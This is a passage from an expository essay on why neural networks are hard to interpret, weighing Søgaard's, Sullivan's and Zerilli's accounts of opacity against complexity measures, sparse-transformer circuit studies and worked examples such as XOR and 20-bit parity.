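A neural network usually learns from small batches of data in a random order, and each batch changes parameters that earlier batches have already changed. The final parameters can therefore depend on the order. A model with one parameter, w, can show this. Suppose it estimates how many payments a borrower has missed, and its estimate is w for every borrower. The training data contain one borrower with one missed payment and another with three. During training, w starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each borrower's number in turn.

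- If the borrower with one missed payment comes first, w moves to 0.5 and then to 1.75.
- If the borrower with three comes first, w moves to 1.5 and then to 1.25.

A model that simply took the average would arrive at 2 in either order.

This model always outputs w, so its outputs aren't puzzling. But someone who knows the two borrowers and sees that w is 1.75 has to try both orders to find out which one produced it. With 20 borrowers there would be about 2.4 quintillion possible orders. Søgaard makes the same point about a neural network with two parameters. Millions of examples may have affected each parameter, some of them several times, and engineers often don't record the order. In naive Bayes, by contrast, the 60% comes from a count that anyone can repeat.

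The order of training makes no difference to inference-opacity. Søgaard argues for this by noting that a network's random starting values could, with a tiny probability, exactly match the final parameters of another, fully trained network. The two networks would be identical, and so equally easy or hard to explain, although one of them had not been trained on any data.

He allows an exception for ID5R, an algorithm that builds a decision tree one example at a time but ends with the same tree whatever order the examples come in. Incremental training causes training-opacity only when the algorithm lacks this guarantee.

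Part of the problem is poor record-keeping. Anyone with a log of the starting value and the order could retrace the one-parameter model's two steps. Søgaard accepts that a network's training history is inaccessible only when nobody has kept it. When someone has, the remaining difficulty is its length. He estimates that a summary would have to cover at least m × n² interactions for a network with n parameters trained on m batches, which is 10<sup>18</sup> for a million of each. A log of a million steps is too long to read, so the amount of training matters as well as the fact that it happened in order.

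### Whether the properties matter only together

One objection to testing the properties separately is that neural networks may be opaque because they have all the properties at once. Søgaard replies that some networks do not have them all, since some have no nonlinear functions and others use parameters with only two possible values. All the networks relevant here are large, instrumental and incremental, but so are some models that researchers usually call transparent, such as online random forests, which update their trees as new data arrive. Søgaard has found no small inference-opaque model in the literature and hypothesizes that none exists, but he admits that he cannot prove that size is the only sufficient cause.

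The random forests are a weak example because they do not show that the combination of the three properties is harmless. By Søgaard's own reasoning about size, a large enough forest is inference-opaque, whatever researchers usually call it. A small forest is transparent, but it lacks one of the three properties.

The test also adds each property only to a small model, so it cannot detect a property that does little harm in a small model but a great deal in a large one. A linear model with 1,000 coefficients and a neural network with 1,000 weights are equally large, but a reader can interpret each coefficient on its own, while the effect of one weight generally depends on many others. Size could be sufficient for inference-opacity and still not explain that difference. Søgaard's hypothesis about small models is easier to test, because one small model that experts could not explain would refute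 it.

### Missing evidence about the world

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that when scientists use a model to understand diseases or the weather, the main obstacle is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about. She calls this link uncertainty, and considers it a greater obstacle than the model's complexity or opacity.

She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. He placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbors were of the other kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. The model showed that fairly mild preferences could segregate a neighborhood, but it could not explain any real city until researchers had evidence that such preferences affect where people move. Knowing whether someone had run the model with coins or on a computer, or in which programming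 language, would not have helped explain a real city.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One network classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or healthy. Doctors already know that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer, so the network can help to explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- Deep Patient, trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts diseases such as schizophrenia. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which its designers attributed to the fact that doctors test for diabetes in routine check-ups. This suggests that the network partly relies on doctors' decisions to order tests. It can show that records make prediction possible, but not why a patient becomes ill.
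- A third network guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. When it had five photographs of each person, its accuracy score was 91% for men and 83% for women. Its designers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and photographic conventions, which have nothing to do with hormones.

The three cases are equally opaque but differ in how much understanding they provide, so Sullivan concludes that something other than opacity must explain the difference. She makes an exception for models about which people know only the inputs and outputs. She argues that neural networks are not such models, because their designers know how they trained and tested them.

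Her comparison shows that an opaque model can contribute to scientific understanding, but not that complexity is harmless to people who want to understand the model itself. She accepts that hidden details can prevent them from understanding it. If an applicant asks why the bank's network refused a loan, better evidence about what causes people to default would not answer the question, because the applicant is asking about the network.

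Even for scientists, opacity and link uncertainty are hard to separate. Grote describes networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. An examination found that many of them relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Plenty of medical evidence showed that Covid-19 affects the lungs, but it did not apply to these networks. Researchers could discover this only by finding out what the networks were using. Sullivan herself wants designers to check for such shortcuts with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, so the evidence she asks for depends partly on making the model less opaque.

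Beisbart replies in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025) that a scientist understands why something happened only if they have a largely correct explanation, accept it with good reason, and can draw conclusions from it. Beisbart applies this to networks that predict the weather. A conventional weather simulation contains equations for the motion of air that are laws of nature or follow directly from them. The designers of a typical network can say only that it turns today's measurements into a successful forecast. The network may contain an explanation of the weather, but they usually cannot tell whether it does, so they cannot use or justifiably accept that explanation.

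In one of Beisbart's examples, researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on the orbits of planets. But they had built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network, so much of the explanation was there from the start. Beisbart still thinks scientists can use neural networks within a longer investigation to infer facts that help to explain something, and he thinks this is what the optimists have had in mind.

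## Complexity and the number of parameters

Søgaard tested five properties and found that only the number of parameters was sufficient for inference-opacity. But researchers have several other ways to measure a model's complexity, and two measures can rank the same pair of models differently. Anyone who says complexity makes neural networks hard to interpret therefore has to specify which measure they mean.

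### Counting the parts of a model

The number of parameters depends partly on how the model is written. A duplicate income column gives the bank's formula a fourth parameter, but only the sum of the two income coefficients affects a score. The XOR network has a similar redundancy, because rescaling a hidden neuron leaves the outputs unchanged. Each of the two hidden neurons therefore has one redundant parameter, so seven numbers are enough to determine what the nine-parameter network computes.

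Statisticians also use a model's effective number of parameters, which measures how closely the fitted model follows its data. To find it, they raise the recorded answer for one training case by 1, fit the model again, and measure how much its output for that case changes. They repeat this for every case and add up the changes. If a model outputs the average of ten borrowers' missed payments, its output changes by 0.1 each time, so it has one effective parameter. A model that outputs half the average has half an effective parameter. An ordinary linear regression has as many effective parameters as coefficients, if none of them is redundant. Training methods that keep the coefficients close to zero reduce the number.

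To compare different types of model, *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) defines a classifier's "decision complexity" as the minimum number of parameters it needs to make a prediction for a new case. For a linear model, this is the number of features, plus one if the model has a constant. For a neural network, it is the number of connections. For the nearest-neighbour method, it is the number of training cases, because a person following the method by hand would have to compare the new case with all of them.

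For a decision tree, Jo and colleagues count every test and every ending, which doesn't quite fit their own definition. The balanced tree with 1,024 endings has a decision complexity of 2,047, although any one prediction uses only ten tests and one ending. Friedler and colleagues counted the operations behind one prediction and compared that count with people's speed and accuracy. For a tree, such a count would include only the path that the applicant's case takes. Decision complexity is closer to what the auditor has to read. Keeping it low reduced accuracy in the experiments by Jo and colleagues, where the best complex models were about 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the trees at the same limit on unfairness between groups.

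### One parameter that can fit any labels

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible yes-or-no combination. For example, suppose a bank uses rules of the form "approve if income is above t". It can choose t to approve or refuse any single applicant, but no value of t approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer, so the VC dimension of this family is 1. Linear classifiers with d features have a VC dimension of d + 1, which is also their number of parameters.

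This match between the two numbers is not general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against confusing them and gives the standard counterexample:

output = sign(sin(ax))

This classifier answers "yes" if the sine of ax is positive and "no" if it is negative. It has one parameter, a, and an infinite VC dimension. To see why, take the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and suppose that someone wants the answers yes, no, yes. Setting a = 101π works:

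| x | ax | Equivalent angle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1π | 0.1π | yes |
| 0.01 | 1.01π | 1.01π | no |
| 0.001 | 0.101π | 0.101π | yes |

The third column removes full turns of 2π, which don't change the sine. For any other combination of answers, a is π, plus 10π if the first point should get a "no", 100π if the second should, and 1,000π if the third should. The pattern continues for 0.0001 and beyond, so the single parameter can produce any labels for any number of points.

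Each new point adds a digit to a/π, where a is the parameter, and the digits list the points' labels. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) uses a related method to approximate any dataset, including images and sounds, with a smooth function that has one parameter. Boué points out that the parameter stores all the information directly, without compression or learning.

The VC dimension is finite if the parameter *a* can take only finitely many values. *Coresets for Data Discretization and Sine Wave Fitting* (2022) proves that in a sine-fitting problem with n data points and whole-number frequencies from 1 to N, the VC dimension grows no faster than the logarithm of nN. Similarly, a computer that stores *a* in 32 bits can distinguish at most 2<sup>32</sup> values, so the VC dimension is at most 32, because labelling 33 points in every possible way would take 2<sup>33</sup> different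 classifiers.

The VC dimension helps predict how much data a family of models needs, but it describes the whole family, not the one model that training produces. The sine classifier with a = 101π has a rule that fits on one line, however flexible its family is. Its behaviour is still hard to picture, because its output alternates over 101 intervals between x = 0 and x = 1.

### A million endings or one sentence

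Description length is the number of bits in the shortest complete description of a model, in some agreed language. It captures the complexity of the sine classifier, since a description has to include every digit of the parameter *a*. The main drawback is that no algorithm can find the shortest description of every model, so the 5.56 terabytes that hold Kimi K3's parameters are only an upper limit on its description length.

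The 20-bit parity function shows how much the length of a function's description can differ from the size of a model that computes it. The function takes 20 yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are "yes". That sentence describes it completely. But a decision tree for the function has 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 leaves, because changing any one input changes the answer, so every branch must test all 20 inputs.

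A neural network can be much smaller than the tree. The XOR network already computes 2-bit parity, and it extends to 20 inputs with 20 hidden neurons. They all receive the sum of the inputs, s, and have biases of 0, −1, −2 and so on down to −19:

f = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2·ReLU(s − 19)

The output alternates between 1 and 0 with each further "yes". The network has 441 parameters: 400 weights from the inputs, 20 hidden biases, 20 outgoing weights and one output bias. On this task, the supposedly interpretable type of model is thousands of times larger than the supposedly opaque network.

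Now suppose a coin toss had decided the output for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of inputs. The tree would still have hundreds of thousands of endings, but no single sentence could replace it, because any complete description would take about a million bits. A reader could trace any single input to its output but would find no general rule. Two trees of similar size can therefore differ enormously in how much there is to understand.

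### Measuring what a model does

*Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) proposes three measures of complexity that apply to any type of model. They are based on how a model's outputs respond to its inputs, rather than on the model's parts.

- The number of features used. For each feature, a computer replaces its value in a sample of cases with values from other cases. If any prediction changes, the model uses that feature.
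- Interaction strength. The method estimates the average effect of each feature and adds these effects up to form a simplified model with no interactions. Interaction strength is the sum of the squared differences between the real model and this simplified one, divided by the sum of the squared differences between the real model and its own average output. A value of 0 means that the average effects reproduce the model exactly.
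- Main effect complexity. The method draws each feature's average effect as a curve, approximates the curve with straight segments, and counts the coefficients that the segments need. A straight line needs one. The final figure is an average over all features, with more weight on those that affect the output most.

The bank's formula uses two features and has an interaction strength of 0 and a main effect complexity of 1. The XOR network also uses two features, but its interaction strength is 1 if the four input combinations are equally common. Each input has opposite effects depending on the other, and these cancel out on average. The simplified model therefore outputs 0.5 every time, as the best linear model does, and captures none of the variation in the network's output. Measured by interaction strength, this nine-parameter network is as far from a simple sum as the 20-bit parity tree.

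Molnar and colleagues calculated the measures for several models on real data. These are some of their results for a dataset on superconducting materials, which has 81 features:

| Model | Mean squared error | Features used | Interaction strength | Main effect complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 337.4 | 81 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Decision tree, two levels | 417.6 | 3 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Larger decision tree | 325.0 | 8 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
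| Random forest | 167.4 | 81 | 0.25 | 3.0 |

A tree with two levels contains at most three tests, and almost anyone can read it, but its interaction strength is nearly the same as that of a forest of many trees. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that short trees can score as complex, because the measures do not account for a model's structure. They designed the measures to show how well a later summary, such as a plot of each feature's average effect, will represent the model. When interactions are strong, the average may not describe any individual case. Readers need such a plot to understand the forest, but they can read the tree's three tests directly.

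### Søgaard's argument about size

Søgaard argues that large models are hard to interpret because human memory is limited. People cannot get to know every parameter of a large enough model, or keep them all in mind while reconstructing an output. Even recognizing that two networks compute the same function becomes difficult, because a layer of just ten neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing the function.

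Søgaard expects many machine learning researchers to object that a naive Bayes classifier stays transparent at any size, because a reader can look at each of its probabilities separately. He replies with an example about film reviews. A positive review of 50 words may contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a classifier's verdict is then easy to explain by saying that the four outweighed the two. A review of 100 words may contain eight and four. As reviews get longer, they eventually contain more relevant words than anyone can hold in short-term memory. Sometimes a few words decide the verdict and the rest can be ignored, but he notes that many problems have no such short solution. He concludes that naive Bayes models with millions of parameters are opaque, as are decision trees with thousands of nested conditions.

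The example is weaker than it looks, because the reviews get longer while the classifier stays the same. A classifier with a million words in its vocabulary still uses only six of them for the short review. The number of parameters that affect that one output is what overwhelms the reader of the long review. The total number of parameters does matter to someone who wants to know how the classifier treats all possible reviews, and Søgaard's definition includes why a model gives its outputs "in general". But even then, each occurrence of a word in a naive Bayes model multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever the other words are, so a person can look up one word and say exactly what adding it to any review would do.

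Søgaard's hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque also depends on how size is measured. A sine classifier that stores the labels of a million points has only one parameter, so it is as small as a model can be by parameter count, but nobody could look at that parameter's million digits and describe the classifier's behaviour. Søgaard could answer that a million-digit number is not small, which would mean measuring size by description length instead of parameter count.

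Some rules are short by either measure, but their results are still hard to predict. Suppose the bank multiplies an applicant's income in thousands by 387, keeps the last three digits, and approves the loan if they are below 500. At an income of 40, the product is 15,480, so the bank approves. At 41 it refuses (867), at 42 it approves (254), and at 43 it refuses again (641). An expert can explain each decision by stating the rule and doing the calculation. But nobody can tell what a small raise would do without calculating it, so the rule fails the stricter standard that Räz took from the philosophy of science. The rule is a counterexample to the hypothesis if understanding a model requires anticipating what it will do, but not if being able to state the rule is enough.

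### Three million weights, one thousand coefficients

The claim that a large number of parameters is enough to make a model opaque can be tested more directly with a network that has 1,000 input features, three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, and one output. The network has no biases or nonlinear functions, so every neuron passes on its weighted sum. Each hidden layer has 1,000 × 1,000 weights and the output has another 1,000, for a total of 3,001,000.

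Without nonlinear functions, any stack of layers is equivalent to one linear model, and a miniature version shows what happens to the weights. Suppose that two hidden neurons compute h1 = x1 + 2·x2 and h2 = x2, and that the output is 3·h1 − h2. Substituting the first two formulas into the third gives

3·(x1 + 2·x2) − x2 = 3·x1 + 5·x2

The simplified network has no hidden neurons and is a linear model with coefficients 3 and 5. The large network can be simplified in the same way. A computer multiplies the 1,000 output weights through the three layers, which takes about three million multiplications and gives 1,000 coefficients, one for each input feature. Apart from rounding, the resulting linear model gives the same output as the large network for every input.

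Reading 1,000 coefficients is still tedious, and Søgaard might call a linear model of that size opaque too. But the network is no harder to understand than the linear model, even though it has 3,001 times as many parameters. The hidden neurons can be understood in the same way, because each is a weighted sum of the inputs and the same method finds its coefficients. Having many more parameters is therefore not enough to make a model harder to understand than a linear one.

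Søgaard's argument is consistent with this result if "size" means the size of the smallest model that computes the same function. That makes the claim more plausible but harder to apply, because counting a network's weights is easy, while showing that no small equivalent exists is harder. Multiplying the weights together gives the small equivalent of the linear network, but this no longer works once there is a ReLU between the layers.

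### What happens as networks grow

If parameters themselves cause the difficulty, larger networks should be harder to interpret. But a larger network might also have enough units to give each learned feature its own, which would make each unit easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) started from this idea in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*.

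One study compared nine image classifiers, ranging from GoogLeNet, an early network with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The study tested 84 randomly chosen units from each network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new images and had to pick the one that activated the unit more strongly. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed quality checks.

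With natural images as examples, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. Most differences between the networks were too small to be statistically significant, and none of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet. These networks are tiny by the standards of 2026, and the largest has only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger ranges.

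The experiment also measured only single units, so whole networks could become harder to understand even if the score per unit stayed constant. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Testing a network with a hundred times as many units would cost a hundred times as much, even if each unit were just as easy to understand.

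*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) tested 23 downloadable language models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study is part of a dispute about whether single neurons have readable meanings, but it measured how many neurons a model needs. For each token, the researchers kept only the most strongly activated neurons in the model and set the others to zero. They then found how many neurons they had to keep for the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, to rise by no more than 2.9%.

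In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest only 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons to begin with, so the number it had to keep was much higher. The other families in which every token passes through the whole network showed the same pattern:

| Family | Parameters | Increase in parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase in neurons kept |
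|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The number of neurons rises more slowly than the number of parameters. With each doubling of the parameters, the number of neurons per token rises by a factor of roughly 1.6 in Gemma 3 and about 1.2 in Granite. Someone who reports only the falling share could conclude that larger models are becoming simpler, even though there are more neurons to examine.

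The larger models had to meet a stricter standard, because a larger model usually has a lower loss and 2.9% of that loss is a smaller absolute amount. A better selection method might also need fewer neurons, since the most strongly activated ones are not necessarily the most important. Correcting for either is unlikely to reduce 286,000 neurons to a number that a person could read for each word.

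### Networks with most of their connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) directly reduced the number of connections in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained the models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, the algorithm kept only the largest weights in each layer and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

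The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations of a piece of code. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of internal parts, that could do the task to a fixed standard while every other part stayed frozen at its average value. They measured interpretability by the number of connections in this circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

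One task was to close a quoted piece of text in the code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections, and a person can follow all of it. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

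Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list, depending on whether the list is inside another one. It works by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a failure on new inputs is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit.

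A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they expect that such models will never match the most capable ones. A researcher needed about a day to interpret each of three circuits, even though the circuits looked simple.

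In one of their comparisons, setting more of a model's weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed made the model less capable but more interpretable. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability. The larger model has more parameters, if zeros count. It also takes longer to describe, because the description must specify the position of each nonzero weight, and a tenfold increase in possible positions adds about 3.3 bits per nonzero weight. Its circuits were nevertheless smaller. Each neuron also had fewer connections, which suggests that the difficulty of interpreting a model comes less from its total number of parameters than from how many of them each neuron depends on.

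Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights for interpretability. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed in a body of text, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. They then tested the best rule on text not used to write it. A weight counted as interpretable if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text.

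| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model by Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. A nonzero weight was about six times as likely to have a description in the sparse model as in the other. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. The descriptions Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim obtained also identify only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

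A small circuit can also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on other tasks and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. He then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model had learned to do this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the sensible task of choosing between "he" and "she" took about ten nodes.

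In another of Drori's tests, the search used only sentences that named one man and one woman. The circuits it found often failed completely on sentences with two people of the same gender, which the full model got right 81% of the time. Removing enough parts of a network can evidently leave a small mechanism that gives the right answers but isn't the one the network uses. Drori set the removed parts to zero instead of to their averages, and suspects that using averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits. His results are evidence against using circuit size to measure understanding, but not against sparse training itself.

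### Active parts and the range of inputs

Large networks have more parameters than small ones, but they also use more parts to produce each output and handle a wider range of inputs. Either of these differences, rather than the number of parameters itself, could make large networks harder to interpret.

For someone who wants to understand one output, the number of active parts is a better measure than the total number of parameters. Kimi K3, for instance, uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. The total can also overstate the work because some large weights may have no effect in practice. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series about the inner workings of language models, large weights may connect parts that are never active together on real text. A reader who could identify these weights could ignore them.

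But the growth remains even if we count only the active parts. The neurons that Gemma 3 needs for each token are active by definition, and their number rises 20-fold. Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons than keeping all the model's predictions nearly intact. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's activity as compactly as learned features extracted by a separate tool, and they used neurons to trace the circuits behind particular behaviours. This helps someone with a question about one behaviour, but an auditor who has to cover every behaviour needs a different set of neurons each time and eventually has to look at most of the network.

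The November 2026 post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) is about the prompts and documents on which researchers test their explanations of models, rather than the data that models learn from. An explanation that works on familiar text may fail on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safety training, or on patterns that the model has to pick up from the prompt itself. These are the inputs that matter, testingthewaters argues, because people want interpretability partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour. The post proposes testing explanations on such inputs but reports no results.

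Zimmermann and colleagues compared networks trained on about a million images with networks of the same design trained on 400 million, and found little difference in how easy their units were to interpret. For two of the networks, they then replaced the test images that activated a unit most and least with slightly less extreme ones. Participants did much worse, although the networks and the example images had not changed. Drori's circuits also failed on sentences outside the kind he had used to find them.

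A model of fixed size can be much harder to explain over a wider range of inputs, but only if it does something different on the new inputs, so that what a reader learned from the old ones no longer applies. A wider range does not make the linear network with 3,001,000 weights harder to explain, because it has the same 1,000 coefficients for every input. Similarly, one sentence explains 20-bit parity for all 1,048,576 inputs.

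## Nonlinearity and interactions

Nonlinearity can make a network harder to interpret. The network with 3,001,000 weights could be reduced to 1,000 coefficients only because it had no nonlinear functions. But some nonlinear models are short enough to write on an index card. How hard a nonlinear model is to interpret depends largely on whether the effect of one feature changes with the values of the others.

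### Coefficients, curves and interactions

A linear model has one coefficient for each feature. An additive model has one curve for each feature and adds up their values. Suppose the bank decides that income above 60 thousand should not count, and that a first missed payment is often an oversight. In its new formula, each thousand of income up to 60 adds 0.5 points, the first missed payment subtracts 2 points, and every later one subtracts 10. An applicant who earns 80 thousand and has missed two payments scores 20 + 30 − 12 = 38. No single coefficient describes income any more, but a missed payment lowers the score by the same amount whatever the applicant earns, so the bank could print the formula as two graphs.

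When a model's features interact, a separate graph for each feature can't fully describe the model. Suppose each missed payment lowers the score by 8 points for applicants who earn less than 40 thousand and by 3 points for everyone else. The effect of a missed payment then depends on the applicant's income.

For a model f with two yes-or-no features, a short calculation detects an interaction:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

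The interaction between two features is the effect of the second feature when the first is present, minus its effect when the first is absent. It is 0 for every linear or additive model. For the XOR network it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

Whether a model is additive can depend on the scale of its output. In a naive Bayes classifier, the amount a word adds to the odds depends on the other words, but the amount it adds to the log odds is fixed, so the classifier is additive on the log-odds scale.

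### Three linear regions

A ReLU network consists of linear pieces. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, define a linear region as a connected set of inputs, as large as possible, on which the network computes one linear function. The XOR network has three, which depend on the sum s = x1 + x2:

| Region | Output | Effect of a small increase in x2 |
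|---|---|---|
| s below 0 | 0 | None |
| s between 0 and 1 | s | The output rises by the same amount |
| s above 1 | 2 − s | The output falls by the same amount |

The inputs interact only because the borders between regions depend on both of them; within each region, there is no interaction. When x1 is 0, x2 can rise from 0 to 1 within the middle region, but when x1 is 1, the same change takes place in the region above 1. In the bank's additive formula, by contrast, the border at 60 thousand depends only on income.

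Søgaard gives a similar example with two threshold functions, where the output of one feeds the other:

- f(x) is 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and x otherwise;
- g(x) is 4·f(x) + 3 if f(x) is above 15, and x otherwise.

Two thresholds allow four combinations, but one is impossible because f(x) is above 94 whenever x is above 30. The chain therefore reduces to three rules. It returns x if x is at most 15, 4x + 3 if x is above 15 and at most 30, and 12x + 19 if x is above 30. An input of 20 gives 83, and an input of 40 gives 499. Unlike a ReLU, these functions jump at their thresholds, but a reader keeps track of them in the same way. Søgaard accepts that longer chains are harder to trace, and compares the work to following a decision tree.

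### Nonlinear models that people can read

Søgaard finds that nonlinearity is not enough to explain opacity. He points out that simple tax systems work like a ReLU. A 20% tax on income above 10 thousand is 0.2 × ReLU(income − 10), with income in thousands, and most taxpayers can follow that. Small decision trees are also nonlinear, and researchers generally call them transparent. He adds that trained networks often compute nearly linear functions, yet people still find them opaque.

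Small trees are a stronger example than tax because they also contain interactions. A reader can follow the interaction in the bank's tree because there is only one and the tree shows it.

The best-known evidence that people can read a model made of curves comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015), which predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. In an earlier project on the same problem, neural networks had been the most accurate models, but a rule-learning program trained on the same data had found that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. Doctors knew this was because asthma patients with pneumonia often went straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that sent such patients home because a model rated them low-risk would have put them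 in danger. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and feared that they had learned others that nobody had noticed, so they chose a simpler model.

Caruana and colleagues used an additive model with a small number of pairwise interactions, and it was about as accurate as a random forest. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, but anyone could see this on the asthma graph, and doctors could correct that graph without changing the rest of the model. The graph correctly showed what the model did, but a reader needed to know how hospitals treat asthma to recognize that its predictions would be misleading. A doctor checking one graph at a time still had a good chance of noticing the mistake, and nobody could check the neural network that way.

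### A million possible interactions

An additive model with 20 features has 20 curves. A model with interactions may also have an effect for each of the 190 pairs of features and each of the 1,140 triples. There are 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 combinations of all sizes, including single features. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples.

Any function of 20 yes-or-no features can be written as a constant plus one term for each combination of features, and in general all of the terms are needed. XOR of two features, for example, is x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. Caruana and colleagues drew the effects of pairs of features as coloured maps, but there is no comparable picture for a group of five. Someone who wants the effect of one feature in a model with many large interactions has to specify the values of the other 19 first.

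The count can still exaggerate the difficulty. In this form, 20-bit parity has a nonzero coefficient for each of the 1,048,575 combinations. If the inputs and the output are written as 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, the function is the product of the 20 inputs. Many interactions therefore make a model hard to understand only if no short rule generates them.

### Zerilli's distinction

Philosophers have tried to base a general account of opacity on the difference between linear and nonlinear models. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, distinguishes three kinds of access to a model. A model is fathomable if it is simulatable in Lipton's sense, which requires it to be linear and have few features. It is intelligible if a person can inspect it part by part, which requires only that it be linear. It is tractable if a computer can carry out its calculations, which is true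 of every machine learning model. He considers neural networks tractable but neither fathomable nor intelligible.

On this account, a linear model with 1,000 coefficients is hard to understand only because human attention and working memory are limited. Zerilli thinks neural networks are opaque in a stronger sense, because the effects of their many interacting inputs are practically impossible to separate.

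Søgaard's counterexample is a small naive Bayes classifier with a rule added at the end. The model returns "confident" if the classifier's output probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The combined model is nonlinear, so Zerilli's definition wrongly classes it as unintelligible, when almost anyone can understand it. The definition also conflicts with Zerilli's own classification, which lists random forests and boosted decision trees as intelligible although neither is linear.

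His reason for the distinction is sounder than his definition. If the difficulty is that people can't disentangle the effects of interacting inputs, an additive model should count as intelligible however curved its graphs are. An ensemble of boosted trees, which are built in sequence, may or may not be additive. If every tree tests only one feature, the ensemble is additive, and a computer can combine all the trees that test income into one income curve. If each tree tests five features, the ensemble can contain interactions among five features at a time, which single-feature curves can't reproduce. The number of interactions matters too, since a small tree with one or two is still readable.

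### Turning a network into a decision tree

Søgaard also argues that networks are no less open to inspection than trees, because a network can generally be translated into a tree. He relies on *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022), which builds a tree that gives exactly the same outputs as the network. Each ReLU neuron becomes a yes-or-no test of whether its total is above 0. Once every neuron's answer is known, the network reduces to a linear formula, which goes at the end of the branch.

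For the XOR network, the tree tests whether s is above 0 and then whether s is above 1. This gives four leaves, but one is unreachable because s cannot be above 1 without being above 0. The other three leaves correspond to the network's three linear regions.

Aytekin trained a network with four hidden neurons to compute y = x² from examples between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree had 16 endings, and removing the impossible ones left five:

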